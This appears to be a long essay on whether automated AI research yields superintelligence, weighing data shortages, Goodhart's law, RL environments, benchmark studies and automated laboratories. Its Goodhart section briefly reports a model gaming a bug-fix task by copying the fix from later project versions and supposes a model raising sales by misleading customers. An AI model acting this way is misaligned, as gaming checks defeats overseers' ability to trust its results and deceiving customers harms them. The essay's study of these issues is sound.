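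Anthropic based these ratings on internal records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but the exact figure deserves little weight. People still supervised or directed all the work that Anthropic measured, so AI had probably not yet reached Davidson's AI-human parity.

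The index also measures AI's share of the work, which can rise much faster than the pace of research. Anthropic says that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 80 percent of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 percent of its former time, which makes it 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast.

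Davidson's own estimate allows for a similar limit. He supposes that AI has increased the thinking that goes into research tenfold by the time of parity, but that only half of progress comes from thinking and the rest from computing. Software would then improve about three times as fast, since the square root of 10 is 3.2, and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

AI has improved greatly at research tasks with a clear answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. In CORE-Bench,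 however, someone has already chosen the question, and the published results provide the answer. A model learning to choose its own research questions has no such answer to train on, and Davidson thinks data for this skill is scarce.

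## The case that skill needs practice in the real world

Many skills, such as choosing a research question, offer a model no answers to train on. Tom Reed, who used to work at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks most valuable work is like this. In his essay *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), he argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, could not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized drones or run a large company. Its owners would have to put their models to work and learn from the results, which is slow and expensive. Reed would like this to be true, and asks readers to discount his argument accordingly.

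### Reed's argument

Reed begins by observing that AI systems become good at what they practise. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam long before they could do a lawyer's job, and some still lost at tic-tac-toe. He would expect their skills to be more even if a single general ability drove their progress, and he sees no reason why the unevenness should end when AI research is automated.

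Most tasks offer nothing to practise on, because the human record describes the work without containing it, as if chess had left behind commentary but no games. A model could predict every word of a president's biography without learning how to become president. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach its current level at programming, and he believes most other work is still in that position.

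This is also why Reed thinks better sample efficiency won't help. An algorithm that learns 10,000 times as much from each example still learns nothing if it has no examples. But a learner that can apply lessons from distant experience has relevant examples even when a weaker learner would have none. Someone negotiating with investors for the first time, for instance, has already bargained over rent, read contracts and noticed when people were bluffing. Reed's argument therefore holds only if AI stays bad at applying such lessons to new tasks.

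Simulation could in principle supply the missing practice, but Reed gives two reasons why it would fail. One is that a simulator has to score success, and its makers can't score what they don't understand. If they are wrong about what sways voters, their simulated voters will favor the wrong campaign, and a model can improve its score without getting better at winning real elections. Transformer describes the same problem as circular, because models need to understand messy real situations to generate good data about them, but need that data to understand them.

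Reed's other reason, which he considers more fundamental and more speculative, comes from Hayek's economics. Some of the information a simulator would need does not exist until people reveal their preferences by buying, voting or refusing. He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players ruin it within minutes.

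An experiment with another negotiating game supports him. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook used no human games to train programs to play Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances. Self-play produced a superhuman program in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it produced a strategy incompatible with those of programs that had learned from people. When success depends on what others expect, a program can become very good at playing with its own copies and still misjudge other players. However, the researchers later addressed this by adding records of human games, so existing data helped even where pure simulation failed.

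Reed concludes that the data for superhuman skill in most fields will come only from deployment. An AI company could instead build its own factories and fit its workers with cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would also take a long time and a lot of money. He makes an exception for programming and some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

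### Goodhart's law

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose a company tries 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score on a test of running a restaurant. Each score is the sum of real skill and an error, which comes from anything the test rewards that a real restaurant wouldn't. If skill and error are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the share of the winner's lead that reflects real skill is on average

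σ²(skill) / (σ²(skill) + σ²(error))

where σ, the standard deviation, measures how widely each varies between versions. If both vary equally, half the lead is real. If the error varies three times as much as the skill, only a tenth is real. With a standard deviation of 1 point for skill, the best of 1,000 versions would then score about 10.2 points above average but have only 1.0 point more skill. The best of a million would score 15.4 points above average and have 1.5 points more skill. A thousand times as much searching would add 5 points to the score and half a point to the skill.

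In this example the measure exaggerates real progress. The outcome is worse when a model finds a way to raise its score that requires no skill. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model asked to fix a bug might look up later versions of the project, which already contain the fix. Training would then make the model better at finding the answer but not at fixing bugs.

Reed expects an isolated AI company's scores to climb as though superintelligence were arriving, while its models improve much less at anything outside the laboratory. Customers and voters would correct the mistake. Deployment gives a company measures, such as sales and votes, that are harder to game than a test. Goodhart's law still applies to them, since a model can raise sales by misleading customers.

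### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reached a similar conclusion from AI companies' spending. The companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

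Patel illustrates the difference with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that a model could easily learn this, since classifying images is a standard problem. Patel argues that the biologist's employer never had to build a training programme for the task. She learned how her laboratory prepares its slides, and would learn the next small task in the same way.

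Patel's argument from spending is weaker than the story, because a company can sell Excel skills now and still believe that a better learner is coming. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel himself explains that teaching a skill pays, even when the teaching is wasteful, because a developer can spread the cost over billions of uses.

The later essay also argues that larger models of the present kind won't close the gap with people. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 described a language model's prediction error, L, as

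L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the term for size is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the term for size. The term for data could then grow to 1.82 times its former value without making the total error any worse. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, and estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than these models. The formula describes only how present networks learn in pretraining, so it doesn't rule out the new algorithms that Davidson expects.

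Reed thinks the problem is missing data, while Patel thinks it is that models learn poorly from experience. Once models can learn from experience as well as people do, Patel expects millions of copies to work throughout the economy and pool what they learn. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes his prediction that this could amount to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if algorithms stopped improving. Mowshowitz disagrees with Patel about the period before then, and thinks models that never learn on the job could still transform the economy as people adapted their work to them.

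In December 2025, Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. He also expected diminishing returns from adding copies, because the second thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn less than the first thousand. How quickly the returns fall depends on how much rare problems matter. If a problem arises in one project in 10,000, a thousand copies that each do one project have about a 10 percent chance between them of encountering it, while a million copies will almost certainly encounter it many times.

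The researcher Herbie Bradley, whom Reed credits for much of his own thinking, adds that jobs may change as AI spreads. If AI takes over an accountant's routine work, the accountant will have a different job, and recordings of the old one will describe it badly. A company might therefore have to deploy one generation of models to find out what the next should learn. Bradley warns against assuming that AI can improve inside AI companies without outside help. He also commented on Davidson's essay, and Davidson took from him the division of data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage.

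### How companies make environments and demonstrations

Practice material takes a lot of work to make today. Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments to leading AI developers, says in a guide for job applicants that one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish, and that a typical task takes about a week.

The engineer first finds something that the best models do badly. The most common mistake among new employees is underestimating the models, so the guide suggests making the first idea ten times harder. The engineer then writes a grader, which usually combines software tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to the finished work. Tests are reliable, but the task instructions have to spell out everything the tests check. A language model can assess work that takes an unexpected form, though it may give the same work different scores.

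Checking the grader takes the longest. The engineer reads many of the models' attempts to find out why they failed. A model might fail a good task because it ignored a project's conventions or made an important design decision without asking anyone. It might fail a bad task because the grader required a particular name that the model could not have known. Another bad task required the model to put its finished work on the project's "main branch". The model made its own copy of the project and put the work on that copy's main branch, which the grader did not check, so the model scored zero.

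Mechanize has about 35 people. If each finished one task a week, they would make 1,820 a year, slightly more than the 1,568 that Xiaomi's model attempts in a single training step. Careful handmade tasks are scarce compared with the rate at which training can use them, even though a developer can reuse tasks, buy from many suppliers and let AI write the simpler ones. Mechanize already automates part of its own work.

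Developers buy demonstrations for tasks where nobody can write a reliable grader. An expert does the work, explains the reasoning and often writes the criteria for judging it, and the model learns to imitate the result. Barber and Denain explain that one good example is enough for this kind of training, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in quality. Patel lists job advertisements for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. According to Forethought, Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, had annualized revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, though this includes the money it pays the experts and revenue from customers other than AI companies.

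Suppliers disagree about whether experts are the bottleneck. McIntyre told Transformer that they are for Trajectory Labs, which depends on a small number of skilled attackers. But one founder told Barber and Denain that the hard part is managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding them. For example, a buyer has to make sure that contractors aren't handing in a language model's answers as their own. Both could be right, since there are many accountants and few people who are very good at attacking AI models. The shortage should also spread as models improve, because fewer people in each field will be able to write a task that the models fail or to judge the result.

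Reed takes this piecemeal work as a sign that RL teaches one skill at a time. The work alone doesn't show that, because developers would repair the failures their customers notice even if each repair also improved many other skills. Finding out whether repairs do improve other skills requires testing models on work they haven't practised.

### Software that passes its tests

Reed's main evidence comes from programming. He writes that project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bugs and requests in public software projects. The original study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.

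METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for faulty problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, and nearly all of these changes had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes were written by AI and which by humans.

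The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so a rejection often reflected one reviewer's taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 34 percent of the problems, METR would report 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the solutions that passed.

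Some changes were rejected because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others for the more serious faults of breaking other parts of the program or not solving the problem. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* describes the same gap from the supplier's side, arguing that without a way to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, nobody can know whether an AI can work as an independent engineer.

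This is strong evidence that a test score overstates usefulness, but weaker evidence for Reed's larger suggestion that developers can raise the benchmark score without raising the rate at which maintainers accept solutions. Both rose in METR's data, though the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. METR calls this result shaky, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, among models that were the best when they came out. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in the quality of the code, which the tests don't measure.

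The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found this for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. In February 2026, however, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had tests that rejected correct work. A model trained against such tests would learn to guess what the original programmer wrote.

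### Open-ended research

A study of AI research itself is closer to the dispute with Davidson, and it used newer models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

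This fits Reed's account well. The agents could do the engineering, which can be tested by running the code, but failed to produce good research results, which have no such test. But two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge somebody else's answer harshly. The study also can't show whether the agents lacked practice in the real world or only needed better training of the usual kind.

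### Whether practice in mathematics helps elsewhere

Experiments that train a model in one subject and test it in others measure transfer more directly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas.

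The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Copies trained with RL improved in mathematics and in other areas too, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at other tasks. Imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than RL did, which may explain why the model lost more of its other abilities. The training method can therefore matter as much as the subject, and a survey of finished models that ignores the method will understate how well the benefits of RL transfer.

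Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues reached a more qualified result the same year in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved easily in mathematics, code and science after RL in other areas, but to improve much in logic, simulation or tables, they needed practice in that same area. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers the first three areas heavily and the others lightly.

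If they are right, practice in one subject mostly helps a model use what it has already read about another. That is still transfer, and more than Reed allows when he writes that he has seen no compelling evidence that RL generalises. Absolute Zero also showed transfer when it improved at mathematics by practising on code. But this kind of transfer is weakest in the areas where people have written the least, and those are the areas Reed's argument is about. The founder of one environment company also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

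### Games the player has never seen

The best evidence against Reed comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small video games with no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. To score well, the player must finish in about as few moves as people need. People can solve all the games. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private, so a model can't have memorised them.

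At the release, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. The foundation ran all three tests with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, so the scores are comparable. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory.

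A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in less than six months is hard to reconcile with the view that models can do only what they have practised. In each game, Astra had to gather its own data by trying things, and the number of attempts it needed was comparable to people's. The gap between the two harnesses also suggests that much of Astra's difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already learned, a problem engineers can work on inside the data centre.

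Reed could reply that the games are new examples of a familiar kind. The foundation has published sample games, and a developer could build thousands more like them for its models to practise on. The scores don't show how much developers did this. The games also respond immediately to every move, follow fixed rules and let the player try again. Learning such a game in a few hundred moves is different from learning to manage a company whose decisions take two years to play out. ARC-AGI-3 therefore weakens Reed's claim about practice much more than his claim about missing feedback.

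### Rewards from written criteria

Rubrics can extend RL to fields without exact answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe a simple way to turn a list of criteria into a reward:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the criteria are that the answer recommends emergency care (weight 5), asks how long the pain has lasted (2) and uses plain language (1). An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted scores 6/8, or 0.75. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

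HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that OpenAI grades by doctors' criteria. The best version of this method scored more than a quarter higher on it than training in which a language model gave each answer an overall mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) extended the approach to writing and the humanities. Its model trained with more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 examples. It improved by 5.2 percent on open-ended tests and kept its general reasoning ability.

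These results show that developers can train models well in fields other than mathematics and code. Goodhart's law may still apply, because the tests, like the training, use written criteria or a model's judgement. A better HealthBench score means that answers contain more of what doctors look for, but finding out whether patients recover sooner requires measuring patients' outcomes.

The method also still needs experts, though at a different stage. A speaker on Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that in most fields people have to write the rubric, because models are very bad at detecting their own mistakes in work such as slides. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft the rubrics, but gave the models reference answers to work from. In either case, a rubric can reward only what somebody already knows to look for. It can bring a model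 up to the best existing practice in a field, and perhaps make it more consistent than any expert, but it does little to help find better practices that experts would not yet recognise.

### Trained networks and learning methods

Davidson published his essay for Forethought four months after Reed's and doesn't name him, but it contains a direct reply. A trained model's failure at unfamiliar work is evidence about the network, while Davidson's plan depends on the learning method that produced the network, and he thinks learning methods transfer far better. On this view, METR's results and the experiments with mathematics show that models will need new data for each job, which Davidson accepts, but not that they will need much of it once AI systems have invented a better way to learn.

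Reed had anticipated this point. To choose between two learning methods, a researcher has to try both on some set of problems, and Reed doubts that an isolated data centre has the right ones. Evolution selected learning methods by how well they helped organisms stay alive. If AI systems select a method by its results on benchmarks, it may only be good for learning benchmarks. DiscoRL transferred from some video games to others, but that doesn't settle the question, because all its problems were games.

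In Forethought's essay, Davidson would test each new method on a few real jobs rather than keep all the work inside a sealed data centre, and an AI company can always study its own workplace. The disagreement is therefore about how many real problems the search needs, which depends on how much better the new method is. Suppose the old method masters half the jobs it tries and a new one masters 90 percent. By a standard statistical rule, about 20 jobs for each method would usually be enough to reveal the difference. If the new method masters 60 percent, it takes about 390 jobs for each. Researchers could use a few real workplaces to confirm a breakthrough, but not to guide the many small improvements by which most engineering advances. For those, they would have to rely on simulated tasks and hope that the ranking of methods carried over to real jobs.

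Reed also expects each attempt to take longer than Davidson allows. He told Transformer to imagine that every employee of TSMC, the company that makes most advanced chips, wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions. He thinks it would take months of recording to begin, that the first round of training wouldn't work, and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. If each round took four months of recording and two months of training and testing, one round would fit well within the year that Davidson allows for competitive industries, but six would take three years. McIntyre also told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for present methods, although Davidson has in mind a learner that wouldn't use present methods.

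## How fast laboratories, robots and cars can supply new data

Data is parallel if more people or machines can collect it at the same time, so that spending more produces more of it, and serial if each observation must be finished before anyone can design the next. For example, giving cameras to more of TSMC's employees would produce more recordings, but each attempt to learn from them would still have to wait for the results of the previous one.

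Suppose curing a disease takes ten trials, each designed from the results of the last, and each trial follows patients for two years. The series takes 20 years, and running a thousand other trials alongside it would not shorten it.

### Shortening a series

Researchers can sometimes save time by running tests in parallel instead of one after another. The engineer who looked for a glue's failure temperature by halving the range needed ten tests to divide it into 1,024 parts. If each test took two years, that would also take 20 years. But the engineer could run 31 tests at once to divide the range into 32 parts, then another 31 to divide the part containing the failure temperature into 32 again. This would give the same precision in four years, with 62 tests instead of ten. Running 1,023 tests at once would take only two years.

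This works because the engineer can list every possible next test in advance. In most research, the next experiment depends on something nobody expected, such as a side effect, so no one can list the experiments in advance for a laboratory to run.

An early marker of the outcome can save more time. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted how patients would fare after two years, the ten trials would take two and a half years. A final two-year trial to confirm the result would bring the total to four and a half.

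An early marker is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome it stands for. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. An AI system trained to suppress the irregular heartbeats would have recommended the drugs.

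To validate a marker, researchers need cases in which they know both the marker and the eventual outcome. Old trials can sometimes provide these, and an AI system could search them quickly. But a marker that works for one type of drug may fail for another, so a slow trial is hardest to avoid when the treatment is new.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, discusses these delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He then asks what would still hold it back, as a shortage of planes holds back an air force that has plenty of pilots. His list has five items:

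- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already do.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
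- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Given time, an intelligent system could get around many of them, for example by developing a cell test to replace a slow animal experiment, or by designing a larger particle accelerator. He also thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once, and he believes that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

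One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use, which suggests to him that ideas were in short supply. Better researchers could have shortened each step, but some of the delay came from missing data and some from experiments that built on one another. Biologists noticed the repeating DNA in 1987, but they could match the sequences between the repeats to viruses only after databases had accumulated enough viral DNA, and they published the match in 2005. A 2007 experiment showed that the system protects bacteria, and a 2012 experiment made it cut DNA at chosen places.

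There is no obvious way to avoid some delays. Transformer's example is that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Davidson's side and Reed's mostly agree about such delays, but they disagree about how much of the economy is like the study of ageing rather than a laboratory that gets results overnight.

### What automated laboratories have done

Automated laboratories need to identify their products reliably as well as make them quickly. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. A few months later, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput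 Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, which the software had misidentified as new because it modelled their atoms as more neatly ordered than they were. Adding robots without improving the software would have produced mistaken claims faster.

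OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a problem with a more reliable measurement. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method uses a lysate, the liquid that remains after technicians break open bacteria. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients and their amounts. Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed them, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture had produced. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

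The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made protein at a cost of $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

The schedule shows how much each kind of delay contributed. Six rounds of 20 hours would fit into five days, but the project took about a month per round. The rest of the time went on fixing problems and running large batches, with up to 146 plates of 384 tiny wells in one round. More robots and better organisation could remove much of this delay. The last three rounds took only two months in total.

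People also did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 proposed, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and reformulated solutions that formed solids or that the robots could not dispense accurately. After the third round, they improved the lysate, changed the DNA that encodes the protein, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results jumped in the next round, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5 learning from its own experiments.

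Part of the saving came from Ginkgo's protocol rather than from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the record recipe's cost, and the protocol fixed the dose of each for every mixture, at a lower level than in the record recipe. By a rough calculation from the published costs, the smaller doses alone would have cut the price to about $560 a gram if the yield had stayed the same, which is about half the saving. GPT-5 found mixtures that raised the yield despite the smaller doses.

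The project also shows why the experiments were necessary. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, rated GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs that model had rated poorly. When Smith and colleagues tried to make 12 other proteins with one of the best recipes, a standard test detected only six, so each new protein may need its own search.

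### Faster experiments and better guesses

Other laboratories get their answers much sooner. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University published in May 2026. It makes light-emitting crystals in small flowing droplets, measures their brightness and adjusts the recipe. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. At that speed, AlphaGo Zero's 196 rounds of improvement would take less than a day if each round needed only one experiment.

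Experiments on yeast are slower. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that searched about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast and generated 1,933 hypotheses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The Russian article *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) reports that each culture grew for about 20 hours. At that rate, testing the hypotheses one after another would take more than four years, but a laboratory with enough incubators could test them all in a day. The researchers selected only hypotheses about five amino acids.

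Some of the system's predictions were wrong, and it used such failures to choose later experiments. For example, it predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast more sensitive to high concentrations of sugar, but the experiment showed that lysine protected the yeast, a result that no search of the existing facts had produced. The system also detected that one experiment it was planning had already been done as part of an earlier one. People still prepared solutions, moved some of the plates between machines and checked the plans for safety.

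AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that coordinates more than 20 types of instrument, also needs staff to load chemicals and maintain equipment, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China*. The title of Sisson's (2026) Scientific American article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes this arrangement well.

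Setting up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment also takes time, because engineers usually have to program every step. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that do this work. The agents build a simulation of the equipment, practise each operation in it and then refine it on the real robot. In one test, the system prepared 96 reactions to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, and kept them at 60°C for eight hours. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. If the method works widely, it will shorten the preparation between experiments but not the reactions themselves.

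Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University said in *Science* in August 2026 that ideas were accumulating faster than laboratories could test them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Abolhasani proposed connecting laboratories so that they could learn from one another's results and repeat fewer experiments.

A more capable model can also reduce the number of tests by making better guesses. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. Raising the success rate from one in eight to three in ten cuts the average number of designs a laboratory has to test for each success from eight to just over three. These are Anthropic's own figures, and attaching to a target is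 only an early step towards a drug. Later steps include trials in patients, which take years.

### Who gathered the data for Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that needed very little laboratory work. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 Claude agents searched a database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria.

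Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same system for four years. He had used Claude to write code and manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. He told the New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he worried Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre acknowledges that the overlap could be a coincidence, and nobody has produced evidence that his findings reached the agents.

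Other people had gathered nearly all the data. Scientists had collected the DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats, and Anthropic's researchers gave Claude five known enzymes as examples. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. The first evidence that the repeats produce RNA came from another group's experiment on infected bacteria, published in 2022. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's laboratory put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and confirmed that they produce small RNA molecules there too.

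If Anthropic's account is right, the human record contains discoveries that its collectors never noticed, and AI can find some of them in a day. This is good news for systems that learn from existing data, but the AI did not gather its own data, and it could find only what was already in the record. Nobody yet knows what the biological system it found is for, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active. Both questions need more experiments.

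The dispute may also affect what AI companies can learn from deployment. Mestre told the New York Times that he was ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Researchers who suspect that a company learns from their conversations may stop sharing unpublished results with it, even if the suspicion is wrong.

### The robot data gap

Robots have far less recorded data to learn from than language models do. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model.

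A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 90,000 years to finish them.

A robot needs a different kind of data, which pairs video with the commands that moved its motors. People usually collect it by steering a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, repeatedly. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which a group of people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

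He doesn't mean this as a forecast, and two of its assumptions are weak. One is that collection won't speed up. In November 2025, Generalist AI said it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is about 60 years of data each year. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11.

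The other weak assumption is that a robot needs as much movement data as a language model needs text. Developers already start robots from models that have learned about objects and instructions from the web, so the robots mainly have to learn how to move, and nobody knows how much data that takes. Goldberg still considers the shortage massive, as he explains in the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

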